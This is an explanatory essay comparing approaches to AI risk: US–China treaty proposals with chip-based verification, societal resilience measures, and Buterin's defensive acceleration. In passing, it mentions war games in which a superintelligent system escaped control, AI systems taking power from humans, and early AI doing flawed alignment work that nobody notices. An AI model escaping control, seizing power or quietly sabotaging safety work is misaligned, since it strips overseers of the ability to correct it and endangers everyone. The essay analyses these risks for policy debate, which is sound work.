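The difference in duration comes from two of Alexander's fears. The first is that a long agreement would break. New START and its predecessor limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and the treaty expired in 2026. By his account, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The second is that a hidden project with a tiny share of the world's chips would become dangerous, which he expects to take somewhat more than a decade. He therefore wants to use the time quickly, with expert-level AI doing most of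 the alignment research.

Scher and colleagues think this plan relies too much on the AI. Early human-level systems might be misaligned or too weak to solve the alignment problem, and making them stronger would add to the danger. Their draft treaty would stop developers from building such systems. Choosing between the plans means comparing the chance that a treaty breaks down within a few decades with the chance that AI systems do bad alignment work and nobody notices. Neither plan provides much evidence about the second risk.

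The proposals also differ in how fully they specify the way decisions would be made. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A describes in detail how governments would see each other's computing but gives no procedure for deciding what to forbid, so the stronger party would settle the matter by bargaining. Kokotajlo concedes that the scenario is vague about how the negotiations go and how much power other countries end up with. The MIRI draft has a procedure, but at first only the United States and China would have a vote, so a country such as India or France would be bound by limits those two had set.

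### How inspectors would check

Both plans depend on chips because developers train frontier models on large clusters of them, which inspectors can monitor more easily than data or algorithms. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), by the United Nations' scientific advisers, notes that the compute needed for this training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade.

Inspectors would first have to find the chips. New chips are easier to find than existing ones, because only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them. Most of those factories are in the US, China, or places with close ties to one of them. Taiwan, where much of the production takes place, already accepts IAEA inspections without belonging to the nuclear nonproliferation treaty, and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI. To find existing chips, governments would use sales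 records, electricity consumption, satellite images and informants.

Kokotajlo says about 99% of the computing power useful for AI progress is in large data centres that governments could declare, and about 1% is in laptops and small servers. Alexander reports the group's estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Both estimates come from supporters of the plan, and smuggling gives some reason to doubt them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's computing power, though the true figure could be between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The research group C4ADS (2026) says its count of diverted chips is almost certainly too low.

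On Epoch AI's central estimate, if the Chinese government hid a tenth of the smuggled chips, it would be hiding over 3% of the country's total, more than twice what Plan A allows for. That share would shrink as China acquired more chips, but Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the number of hidden chips rather than their share of the total. Chinese officials may know more about the smuggled chips than the American officials whom the smugglers evaded, but Kokotajlo worries that they don't. If they don't, the Chinese government couldn't prove its good faith even if it wanted a deal.

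After finding the chips, inspectors would have to establish whether they were training a new model or running a finished one for customers, since the same chips can do both. One method relies on chips exchanging far more data during training, when thousands of them repeatedly share corrections to the model's weights over a fast internal network. A data centre that only runs finished models can mostly manage without that network. The AI Futures Project proposes removing it and limiting how fast each rack of chips can communicate with the rest. The corrections for a model with a trillion weights come to about a trillion bytes. At 10 megabytes per second, a rack would need more than a day to send them once, and a training run requires a great many such exchanges. However, engineers have developed training methods that need much less communication, and nobody knows how well they would work across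 a whole frontier data centre.

Inspectors could also record what goes into and comes out of the chips, then repeat a random sample of the calculations on a separate machine. If an approved model produced the answers, the results will match. A small sample can be enough. If inspectors repeat one calculation in every thousand, an operator who slips in 1,000 forbidden calculations has about a 37% chance of escaping notice. With 5,000, the chance falls below 1%, and training a large model would take far more calculations than that.

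A rival that built the separate machine might use it to steal secrets. The working paper *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes equipment that could be added to existing data centres and would keep confidential data inside the building. Its author doubts that inspectors could rely on totals alone, such as the FLOP used to train a model. Lawfare describes a smaller demonstration in which the non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic showed how organisations could inspect one another's code and then run it on private data. The participants wanted the demonstration to succeed, but hostile intelligence services would not cooperate in the same way.

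Alexander expects the monitoring technology for Plan A to take one or two years to develop. Rodriguez and Cox put its initial cost at several billion dollars, plus 0.1–1% of the price of each new data centre. Scher and colleagues would start without waiting for it, using inspectors who have continuous physical access to the chips, and add automatic checks later so that owners could use their chips more freely.

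### If a small cluster is enough

This monitoring would be of little use if someone could train a dangerous model without a large data centre, perhaps by linking many ordinary computers. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that the largest successful training run across scattered machines reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and even that used specialised AI chips. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world, an effort that a government could hardly organise in secret.

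Better algorithms are a more serious threat, because they reduce the computing needed. In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, one commenter argued that open research would help somebody find and publish a method that produces superintelligence on modest hardware. The commenter wanted governments to restrict what AI researchers tell each other, as the US has long restricted research on military radar and nuclear weapons. Others replied that Plan A includes measures to slow algorithmic progress, and that most past improvements in algorithms help only at large scale. One of the plan's authors said that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge whether an AI system is safe, but he was open to a stricter version if governments had the will.

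Secrecy also wouldn't stop the two governments from deceiving each other. If American and Chinese officials watched each other's laboratories and both learned of a very efficient algorithm, each government could run it in secret. A treaty that depends on counting chips can't easily survive that discovery, even if nobody else learns of it. Alexander accepts that a deal between mistrustful states becomes impossible once a university's computers can train a dangerous AI, which is another reason he wants to finish within a few decades.

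Kokotajlo replies more generally that if a secret project with 100,000 chips could reach superintelligence in two years, the leading companies, with far more chips, could get there in a few months if unrestrained. People who think small projects are too dangerous to govern should be even more alarmed by the present race. If computing power is instead a real bottleneck, progress will be slower and a treaty easier to enforce.

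This is a good argument against using the risk of secret projects to justify racing, but it doesn't show that a treaty would work. Under Plan A the open projects would obey a ceiling, so a secret project could overtake them even if it was slower than they would have been in a race. The plan works only if the secret project is slow in absolute terms, at least until the alignment work is finished. Scher and colleagues rely on the same condition, and their ban on research is meant to keep it true for longer.

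### Acting on the evidence

Even good monitoring leaves decisions to people. If the chip count at a site is 2,000 short, someone has to judge whether a clerk made a mistake or a government is building a secret cluster. If it is a secret cluster, someone has to decide how to respond, perhaps during an unrelated crisis.

Plan A proposes that research data centres publish logs of their activity as it happens, so that rival companies, foreign governments and independent scientists can all check for dangerous or prohibited work. Kokotajlo worries that companies could break the rules between monthly audits, and that a small group of officials might mistake a dangerous training run for harmless safety research. The logs would help outsiders monitor declared sites but would reveal little about hidden ones.

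The second decision is harder, and Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that Plan A gets the incentives wrong. Nuclear deterrence works because the US fears that Russia would strike back if attacked. By the same logic, neither side would destroy the other's data centres, even after the other had cheated. If the US broke the deal, China could either join the race or destroy American data centres and lose its own in return, which would do enormous damage to its economy. Destroying the American data centres wouldn't even restore the balance, because the US would already have pulled ahead and could copy its weights and algorithms to safety first.

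Kokotajlo intends destruction as a last resort, and thinks both sides would have more reason to keep the deal each year because a breakdown would do more damage. But the growing damage would also make each side more reluctant to punish the other. A side that cheated in small steps might reasonably expect only protests. The kill switches and foreign sites would usefully reduce the risk of retaliation starting a war, but the side that retaliated would still suffer substantial harm.

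The MIRI draft has a related weakness, because its executive council needs consensus for new decisions and so couldn't be relied on to punish either of its founding members. Scher and colleagues expect the US and China to keep their own means of verification and enforcement, because neither trusts the other. If one of them cheated, the other would have to confront it on its own evidence, much as it would without a treaty, though the treaty would provide earlier warning and an agreed definition of a violation. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the nuclear nonproliferation treaty didn't stop North Korea from leaving it and building a bomb, and that their own agreement couldn't tolerate even one such failure.

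### Whether governments would agree

Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt. They think leaders who understood the risk would change their minds, and they propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures that need less commitment. They also warn against waiting for political will, because once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments would have to control its use as well as further training, which would take much more intrusive measures.

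Kokotajlo said in July 2026 that China's leaders probably didn't take loss of control very seriously and thought time was on their side. He expects them to want a deal if they conclude that they can't catch up. The US has less reason to want one while it leads, and he said it was probably the less likely of the two countries to agree.

He is hopeful because governments can change course quickly. In a fair number of the about 100 war games his group has run, the US and China agreed to shut AI down, although usually too late, after a superintelligent system had escaped control. He also points to the Trump administration, which went from opposing AI regulation to imposing an export control on Anthropic's models. That episode shows that Washington can act fast. But keeping American models from foreigners suits a government that wants to stay ahead, and Plan A would require the same government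 to let China catch up.

Kokotajlo has since come to think that the scenario depends too much on China. He would now have the US regulate its own companies first and seek a deal if China raced ahead. One option is to require frontier companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research and training, which he thinks currently take up perhaps half. He guesses that this would slow American progress by 25–50%, and he thinks it would also slow Chinese progress because Chinese developers copy so much from American ones. The rule would need no foreign inspectors, but he describes it as a tentative idea that his group hasn't yet worked out.

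## Resilience: reducing harm after capabilities have spread

Treaties and chip controls help only while governments can still decide who has a dangerous capability. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that this period will be short and that most effort should go into preparing for what follows. In a second essay for the institute, in May 2026, they answered a critic who thought AI's dangers might justify extraordinary government action.

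Kapoor and Narayanan count even technologies as important as electricity and the internet as "normal", because people stayed in control of them and took decades to absorb them. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station, electric motors barely raised measured productivity, because factory owners had not yet redesigned their factories around them. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to change the economy at a similar pace.

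They concede that misuse is different, because a criminal can use a new model on the day of its release without reorganising a company first. Their case for resilience therefore depends on whether society can, without controlling the models, make attacks hard to carry out and easy to recover from. It doesn't depend on AI spreading slowly through the economy.

### One barrier or several

Suppose a criminal asks a model to write a persuasive email to an employee of a large company. A marketing department might ask for the same email, and nothing in the request shows who sent it. The harm comes from combining the email with other steps, such as collecting the employee's details from social media beforehand and using a stolen password afterwards. A model that refused all such requests would be useless for ordinary work. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore want the main defences placed where the attack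 arrives. Filters can scan email, browsers can block malicious sites, and operating systems can limit what an intruder reaches. Companies developed these defences against human attackers and would have to strengthen them against AI, but they wouldn't need to know which model wrote the email.

Advocates of resilience see much less promise in trying to keep the capability scarce. AI has no bottleneck like enriched uranium, because the methods for building capable models are widely known and well-funded rivals can catch up within months. Criminals can ignore a licensing rule. As training gets cheaper, inspectors have to watch more data centres, so a government has to keep making its restriction harsher for it to keep working.

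They also think that when restriction fails, it fails badly. If a country relies on keeping capabilities scarce, a single leak of a model's weights, or a discovery that makes training much cheaper, can expose everyone at once, and the damage will be worse if nobody has built other defences. Restriction may also leave only a few companies in the market, which creates another weakness. In the 2000s so many computers ran Microsoft Windows that worms (programs that copy themselves between machines) could spread very widely. If most applications relied on the same few AI models, an attacker could exploit one flaw in all of them.

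Suppose an attack has to get past five barriers, each of which independently stops half of all attempts. About 3% of attempts succeed. A single barrier that stops 97% of attempts is equally effective while it works, but if it fails, every attempt succeeds. If one of the five barriers fails, only about 6% of attempts succeed.

Combining barriers works only if they fail independently, and they may not. A model that is much better at hacking could weaken email filters, browsers and operating systems together. The criticism is also a little unfair to Hendrycks and colleagues, whose strategy already combines three barriers. However, one open release of an equally capable model gets around all three.

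Kapoor and Narayanan want to build resilience to reduce both the damage that a harmful event does and the chance that a shock, such as a leak of model weights, leads to harm. Many of their recommendations would be useful however AI develops, such as a healthy free press, more technical experts in government, early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. They are more cautious about releasing models openly and spreading AI widely so that defenders have it, because they think these measures would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They therefore want policymakers to be ready to reverse these measures.

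### An attack on a power grid

Bernardi and colleagues' three kinds of adaptation can help identify defensive measures against a particular threat. *Avoidance* makes harmful use harder or less attractive, *defence* makes it less likely to succeed, and *remedy* limits the damage if it succeeds.

Suppose a terrorist group uses AI to find a flaw in a power company's software, breaks in and cuts off a city's electricity. The harmful use is the hacking, the initial harm is the loss of the grid, and the impact is what happens to people without power. State hackers have already disabled grids in Ukrainian cities without using AI. Bernardi and colleagues worry that AI could help much smaller groups do the same. The table combines their suggestions with some from *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper for RAND about living with frequent AI accidents.

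| Kind | Measure | Who acts | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Agreements to trace and prosecute attackers across borders | National governments | Fewer people think an attack is worth the risk |
| Avoidance | Monitoring of the grid's networks for intruders | The power company and security agencies | Staff can remove an intruder before he reaches the controls |
| Defence | AI tools that find and patch flaws | The power company and its software suppliers | The intruder has fewer ways in |
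| Defence | Shared warnings about attacks | Power companies and governments | A method that worked on one company is less likely to work on the next |
| Remedy | Manual controls in working order | The power company | Staff can run the grid without the software they no longer trust |
| Remedy | Backup power | Hospitals | Treatment continues during the blackout |
| Remedy | Drills for restarting the grid | The city and the power company | The blackout is shorter |
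| Remedy | Compensation schemes | Governments | The victims don't bear the whole cost |

The boundaries are somewhat arbitrary. Bernardi and colleagues class network monitoring as avoidance, but one could as easily call it defence, because an intruder the company catches has already started the attack.

Threats of prosecution are probably least effective against people who would become dangerous only because of AI. As Bernardi and colleagues note, small groups may fear retaliation less than states do. A hospital's backup generator, by contrast, helps whoever the attacker is. It also helps after a storm, so the money isn't wasted if no attack comes. But generators and restart drills are suited to blackouts of hours or days. Hendrycks and colleagues fear an attack that burns out electrical transformers, which take years to replace, and restart drills would do little to help with that.

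Remedies also cost money in years when nothing goes wrong. A power company that keeps its manual controls has to maintain them alongside the automation it bought to save money. Jackson thinks this is worth paying for, because a company that can't run its system without AI will find any AI failure extremely difficult to handle. He also wants operators to be able to find out quickly what happened, so they can prevent a repeat and regain public confidence.

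The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) uses a standard formula from national security to relate such measures to one another:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

*Threat* covers who might cause harm and what they can do, *vulnerability* covers the weaknesses that let them do it, and *consequence* covers the resulting damage. Avoidance mainly reduces threat, defence reduces vulnerability, and remedy reduces consequence. If each halved its own factor, the risk would fall to an eighth of its original level. The federation uses the formula to find places to act and doesn't claim that it measures risk precisely. One source of imprecision is that the factors affect each other. For example, an attacker who expects power to be restored within an hour has less reason to attack.

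### Hospitals, schools and laboratories

Large technology companies can pay for their own security, but Kapoor and Narayanan expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk. They want these institutions to get AI-assisted *red-teaming*, in which friendly experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. They would also extend *bug bounties*, payments to outsiders who find and report flaws, beyond the products of technology companies.

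Much of the remaining work is fairly routine. The Federation of American Scientists recommends backup systems, recovery plans and networks divided into sections, so that an intruder in one can't easily reach the others. It also wants governments to rehearse emergencies such as an AI-enabled worm, and to decide in advance what evidence they would need to publicly blame anyone for an attack.

To defend against biological attacks, Kapoor and Narayanan would focus on the steps after an AI has given advice. Someone who has a model's instructions for making a pathogen still needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skills that are hard to learn from text. Companies that make DNA to order can screen their orders better, and governments can track who has dangerous materials. Kapoor and Narayanan would also ask trusted experts to test these controls by trying to make dangerous compounds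 with AI's help, to find out where they fail. These measures also help against bioterrorists who don't use AI.

If the attack succeeds anyway, the harm depends on how soon doctors notice the outbreak and how well they can treat it. The Federation of American Scientists therefore adds disease surveillance, outbreak response plans, and systems for developing vaccines and treatments. These also help with natural epidemics. They don't fully answer Hendrycks and colleagues' objection that developing a cure takes much longer than releasing a virus. Surveillance lets the response start earlier, but it doesn't shorten the time needed to develop a cure.

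The federation also warns against using resilience as an excuse to tolerate hazards that someone could have prevented earlier. It wants developers to protect their model weights and governments to limit the most dangerous capabilities, with resilience as a backup when these measures fail. Kapoor and Narayanan are more opposed to restriction, and believe that with few exceptions it makes society less resilient in the long run.

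Private companies may not do enough by themselves. A company that protects its own systems may still suffer when a badly protected supplier fails, so it has less reason to spend money on protection. Jackson points out that researchers identified this problem after the 11 September 2001 attacks and suggested solutions including cooperation between businesses. He thinks governments could also take the lead.

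Jackson offers governments a more self-interested reason to do so. After a country gets the best AI first, there is still a long period in which it collects the benefits and suffers the accidents. A country that adopts advanced AI later but with less disruption could end up ahead. This argument might persuade a government that cares more about competing with rivals than about terrorism, and it doesn't depend on whether anyone can control the spread of AI.

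### Who has paid for it

In April 2026 Anthropic committed up to $100 million in Mythos Preview usage credits to Project Glasswing, along with $4 million in donations. According to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*, $2.5 million of the donations is for Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, two open-source security projects, and $1.5 million is for the Apache Software Foundation.

Anthropic said that by 22 May about 50 partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 serious flaws. It said the main difficulty had moved from finding flaws to the human work of checking, reporting and patching them. Its funding looks poorly matched to that problem. The credits pay for use of Anthropic's product, and less than 4% of the total is cash that maintainers could spend on staff. AI can also help write patches, so the credits may be more useful for this work than the split suggests.

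Anthropic has since extended the project to about 150 more organisations, most of them providers of critical infrastructure, in over 15 countries. This brings it closer to the places that Kapoor and Narayanan worry about. However, each organisation has to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it gets access, and a school or rural hospital with weak security might not be able to meet them.

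The largest sums come from OpenAI's non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, which put OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba in charge of its work on resilience. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, he announced that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants. The programme covers biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. The foundation expects to invest $25 billion in resilience and life sciences "in the years ahead", but Zaremba doesn't say how much of that is for resilience.

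For biological threats, Zaremba prioritises measures that work against any pathogen, such as protective equipment and cleaner indoor air. In cybersecurity, he plans to spend heavily on organisations that can't afford to keep up. He says OpenAI's early staff believed that whether AI benefited society depended mainly on solving alignment, and that he now regards alignment as one part of the problem. He compares AI with electricity, which caused fires and electrocutions in its early years. Independent testing laboratories and a national electrical code eventually made electricity safe enough for a child to switch on a light. That took decades, and he thinks there are only years to make AI similarly safe.

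Public money has gone into resilience too. Bernardi and colleagues mention that the American defence and health research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, invested in protecting infrastructure before AI tools for finding flaws were widespread. The executive order of June 2026 promised to help rural hospitals and local utilities with security. A month earlier, Kapoor and Narayanan had called the federal government's record on resilience underwhelming, which they attributed partly to its weak capacity for ordinary policymaking.

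They see it as an advantage that resilience doesn't impose costs on AI companies. But somebody has to pay for the hospital's new network, and so far the AI companies contribute what they choose to. If they want society to rely mainly on resilience, they need to say more about who should fund it.

### If AI is not normal

In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan answered criticism from the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, praises their first essay and accepts that much of what people fear from AI has happened before. He notes that new technologies have often created monopolies and displaced workers, and that lockpicks and computer viruses led to better locks and antivirus software without destroying the world. But he takes seriously the possibility that AI will begin to improve itself, which no earlier technology did.

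According to Kapoor and Narayanan, Thompson's main objection is that AI develops abilities even its developers don't foresee, so the history of earlier technologies is a poor guide to its risks. He thinks this could justify a government stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

Kapoor and Narayanan reply that such a ban restricts companies before anyone has shown that the harm will happen, and needs a stronger justification when resilience is an alternative. They want its supporters to say how far they would go, including whether they would ban open-weight models or require approval for every release. They also expect such demands to recur, because AI won't be the last digital technology with dangerous uses. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making information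 online. The version that eventually passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime.

Both sides argue from the difficulty of identifying AI's risks before release. In 2025 Kapoor and Narayanan gave it as a reason to prefer resilience, while Thompson treats it as a reason for governments to be able to hold products back. Some forms of resilience cope well with surprises. A backup generator, for example, works whatever caused the blackout. But a software patch works only against a flaw that somebody has found, and DNA screening may miss a pathogen that nobody has listed. Targeted restrictions have the same problem, because testers can overlook an ability they weren't looking for.

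Thompson's argument is strongest on timing. Replacing a hospital's computers or improving the air in public buildings can take years, while a single release can introduce a new capability. So someone who relies mainly on resilience could still want to delay a release, and even Kapoor and Narayanan accept testing beforehand.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects Kapoor and Narayanan's whole approach. The group expects AI to start improving itself in a loop within two to ten years, and thinks the resulting systems will be so capable that present estimates of what AI can't do will be worthless. Kapoor and Narayanan call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that research might yet show the true risk to be zero. They also expect the defences they recommend against criminals, such as secure infrastructure, to protect against a misaligned AI. That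 seems plausible for a system about as capable as a skilled human attacker, but much less plausible for the systems the AI Futures Project expects.

One can also favour resilience without believing that AI is a normal technology. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique from 2026, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but argues that even a slow change can be entirely unlike those brought by earlier technologies. Its author expects AI to make pathogens much easier to design and produce, and argues that governments would have models capable of this even if companies kept them from terrorists and nobody released one openly. The author concludes that defence matters more because AI isn't normal, and that countries mustn't slow their defensive work while their adversaries speed up attacks.

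The critique also uses Kapoor and Narayanan's own predictions to argue that they underestimate AI. They predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting events such as elections. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites research by the Forecasting Research Institute in which language models had already overtaken the median member of the public, and a projection that they would match the best human forecasters by the middle of 2027. This doesn't yet refute the prediction, because matching the best forecasters isn't the same as outperforming them, but it makes the prediction seem less likely to hold.

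If AI is more capable than Kapoor and Narayanan expect, society needs stronger defences, but those defences are also more likely to fail. The critic rejects Kapoor and Narayanan's premise but thinks their conclusions about resilience could still hold. Scher and colleagues also reject the premise, but they want a halt instead because they don't think any defence would be enough.

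## Defensive acceleration and the wide spread of capabilities

While resilience prepares hospitals, power companies and governments for whatever technologies arrive, defensive acceleration, or d/acc, aims to change which technologies arrive and who holds them. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network with no central owner, proposed the idea in response to a manifesto that the investor Marc Andreessen published in October 2023, calling for more enthusiasm about technology and markets. In *My techno-optimism*, published a month later, Buterin (2023) shared much of that enthusiasm but argued that the direction of technology matters as well as its speed, because some technologies improve the world more reliably than others, and some reduce the harm that others do. He didn't expect the profit motive alone to lead people to develop these technologies.

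In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) turned this view into a programme. The "d" stands for decentralised, democratic, differential and defensive. "Differential" means speeding up protective technologies more than dangerous ones, and the protection mustn't depend on giving central authorities more power. A resilience programme might prepare for a pandemic by having a city rehearse its emergency plan, whereas a d/acc programme might pay someone to invent a cheap device that detects viruses in indoor air, and publish the design so that nobody could withhold it.

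### Four fields of defence

Buterin divides defence into four fields according to the kind of threat.

| Field | Threat | Technologies he favours |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Large objects, such as tanks | Solar panels and batteries that don't rely on a central grid |
| Biological | Small ones, such as viruses | Air filters, wastewater monitoring, open-source vaccines |
| Cyber | Plainly hostile information, such as fraud | Secure chips, and software with mathematical proofs that it works as intended |
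| Information | Information whose hostility people dispute, such as alleged misinformation | Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add corrections to posts |

Buterin illustrates biological defence with a story set in 2042. A new virus appears, and a day after scientists identify its genetic sequence, people can update their pocket air testers to detect it. Instructions for making a vaccine in any modern medical facility should follow within weeks. Filtered air protects most people without any effort. About 60% of people also wear a mask when a tester finds the virus and stay at home if they test positive. The outbreak is over two months later.

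Voluntary measures are enough in this story because the filters already prevent many infections. If each patient would otherwise infect three people and filters halve that to 1.5, masks and tests only have to prevent just over a third of the remaining infections for the outbreak to shrink. This partly answers Hendrycks and colleagues' worry about slow cures, since filters work before a cure exists. But somebody has to install the filters first, and Buterin set his story 17 years in the future.

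### Why defence and decentralisation go together

Buterin thinks free societies do best where defence is easy. His examples are Switzerland and Zomia, the highlands of South-East Asia where people long lived largely outside any state's control. Where attack is easy, he expects people to fight until the strongest rules the rest. He doesn't want defences like medieval castles, which worked well but protected lords. A defensive technology can strengthen a ruler against his own subjects, so decentralisation has to be a separate requirement.

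Buterin explains the programme by asking what goes wrong when people drop one of its elements. Those who drop *defence* want everyone to have powerful technology, whatever it does. Many of them support effective accelerationism, or e/acc, which calls for technology to advance as fast as possible. Buterin accepts that a decentralised version of e/acc might prevent one faction from establishing a world dictatorship. But as long as attack is easier than defence, there is a constant risk of catastrophe, or that someone will offer protection and then rule permanently. AI systems could also take power from humans as a whole.

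Guillaume Verdon, who runs the hardware company Extropic and posts online as Beff Jezos, is a leading supporter of e/acc. He and Buterin debated it on a podcast that Andreessen's venture capital firm posted as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). The show notes, a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, describe e/acc as pushing progress forward as fast as possible and d/acc as accelerating more carefully, to avoid concentrated power and loss of control. They also discussed whether anyone can steer acceleration. Buterin doesn't oppose artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do, but Coinlive reports that he thinks reaching it in eight years would be safer than in four. He would accept a four-year delay but not a 400-year one, and although he prefers the slower path, he doubts whether humanity can choose it.

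People who drop *decentralisation* look for safety in central control. Buterin replies that the centre is often itself a source of danger. He points out that research funded by several major governments may have caused the Covid pandemic, that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the disease was airborne, and that coercive vaccine mandates caused a political backlash. The origin of Covid is still disputed, so the WHO's delay is the better evidence. It shows that when a central authority is wrong, it can mislead everyone who relies on it, although decentralised groups also make and spread mistakes.

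Without *acceleration*, the programme would slow technology down. Buterin thinks this would sacrifice a great deal, because technology and economic growth have done so much good. He also thinks it is unstable unless a totalitarian government enforces it, because whoever cheats gets ahead. He grants that restraint has worked in places, such as nuclear nonproliferation "so far", but says it can't work forever. This is a judgement about governability, but it doesn't include when restraint would fail. If restraint could hold for thirty years, a government might reasonably choose it anyway.

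AI is hard to place in this programme, because a general-purpose model is useful for both attack and defence. Buterin therefore favours AI that people use as a tool and wants to avoid systems that act by themselves for long periods. ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* reports that in February 2026 he criticised a developer's autonomous agent for lengthening the "feedback distance" between humans and AI. Eventually he wants brain-computer interfaces to link people and AI so closely that any superintelligence is partly human.

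### The case for giving everyone capable AI

Someone could support all of this and still hesitate to give everyone the most capable models. The case for doing so relies on further arguments, the first of which is that defenders need these models. Wider access to a model like Mythos Preview would let more people check their own code. According to CoinGape's *Vitalik Buterin Rejects Claim That AI Hacking Can Break Cybersecurity & Crypto*, Buterin calls cybersecurity "naturally defense-favoring", provided developers change how they build software. He wants them to use AI to prove that entire programs are secure, which they can't do without capable models. He admits that "secure" is itself hard to define, since a definition can run to a thousand lines and still omit something important.

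Supporters of wide access also fear a monopoly of power. Buterin explained to 80,000 Hours how a small lead could turn into a takeover. If every AI's capability grows exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between the leader's capability and its rivals' stays constant, but it rises if growth itself speeds up. For example, a developer with a six-month lead has AI about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's if capability doubles every year, four times as capable if it doubles every three months, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month.

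This is a good reason to worry about one company pulling ahead, but it also shows a weakness in open release as a remedy. Publicly available models already trail the best ones by some months. That lag hardly affects the balance of power under slow growth, but under very fast growth, when a takeover is most likely, those models would offer little protection. Preventing a monopoly in that case would require giving people access to the leading models almost as soon as they existed. Under Plan A, the AI Futures Project also wants several countries to reach a similar level, but through an agreement that slows the leaders.

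Buterin has recently used this argument against AI companies that present themselves as the responsible ones. He criticises a version of "Plan C", which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, explains is Alexander's term for any strategy that doesn't work towards a global pause. In this version, safety-minded companies get ahead of less trusted rivals, push for a worldwide halt and share out the gains later. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (December 2026) reports Buterin's objection that several companies might adopt this plan at once and race each other, each treating a competitor's speed or weaker safeguards as a threat. He adds that the leading companies' plans for sharing the benefits focus on their own countries and include no enforceable arrangement for the rest of the world.

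The remaining argument is that controls mostly burden lawful users. A criminal can use a stolen account or an unrestricted model, while a student has to prove who she is. In October 2026, Buterin warned that people might become second-, third- or fourth-class citizens in their access to AI, depending on their credentials and nationality. In Argentina, problems with payment, identity checks and regional restrictions already often limit access to the best models, according to iProUP's *Vitalik Buterin advierte que la IA ultra regulada podría profundizar la desigualdad*. The American export control in June also affected lawful users, including Anthropic's American customers.

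Many advocates of this view have a financial interest in it. Buterin holds almost 90% of his wealth in cryptocurrency, whose value depends on secure software and whose users tend to distrust central authority. Verdon sells technology, and a16z invests in it. The firm discloses that it acts in its own financial interest when it invests in cryptocurrencies. Kapoor and Narayanan, both academics, share some of these concerns but are more cautious about open release.

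Buterin also promotes what he calls "sanctuary technology", systems that provide safety without taking away people's freedom (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026, *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era*). Blockchain Commons, a group that works on digital infrastructure, notes that his examples include open-weight models running on people's own computers and the satellite network Starlink. It objects that a single company owns Starlink, so its users aren't protected from the owner. A downloaded model doesn't have this problem.

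### What nobody can take back

Once someone downloads a model, its developer can't control how it is used, even if the user is a criminal. In July 2026, after an open letter in support of open-weight models, Mowshowitz argued in *AI #179 Part 2* that a law can't both let anyone publish any open model, whatever the government decides, and deal with catastrophic risks. This seems right if some open model will eventually be dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe. Supporters of open release can still argue that present models aren't that dangerous, or that the benefits outweigh the harm.

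Tests give some idea of how dangerous open models were last summer. British and American government institutes found that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, a test of offensive hacking. The leading closed American models averaged 76.2%, iProUP reports. Attackers who relied on open models were therefore well behind. But Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2, the most capable open model until June, and each such improvement is permanent. The White House considered banning Chinese open models after Kimi K3 came out, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #178*. A ban might have discouraged American companies from using the model, but it wouldn't have removed any copies abroad.

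Developers can also leave dangerous abilities out of a model before release. Buterin praised Moonshot for deliberately omitting high-level offensive hacking from the training data for its model Kimi 3.1. He considers limits on who can use a model much worse than limits on what it can be used for. Moonshot's decision limits use, and applies equally to an Argentine student and an American bank. He also said the world needs as much time as possible to check old code before the most powerful cyberattacks arrive.

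This is restriction at the earliest point in Bernardi and colleagues' chain, and it also hampers defenders. Mythos was useful to Mozilla because it could find flaws, so a model without that skill protects less software. Attackers with enough data and computing power might also be able to train the ability back in. Buterin himself says that having to retrain an open model before misusing it is a speed bump.

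Unexpected abilities make open release riskier still. In December, Mowshowitz warned in *AI #197* that AI will develop abilities nobody had considered, and that the consequences could be worse if closed American models didn't have a large lead. A company that withholds a model can release it later, but it can't reverse an open release, so uncertainty about a model's abilities favours waiting. This reason to wait is much weaker once somebody else has released an equally capable model.

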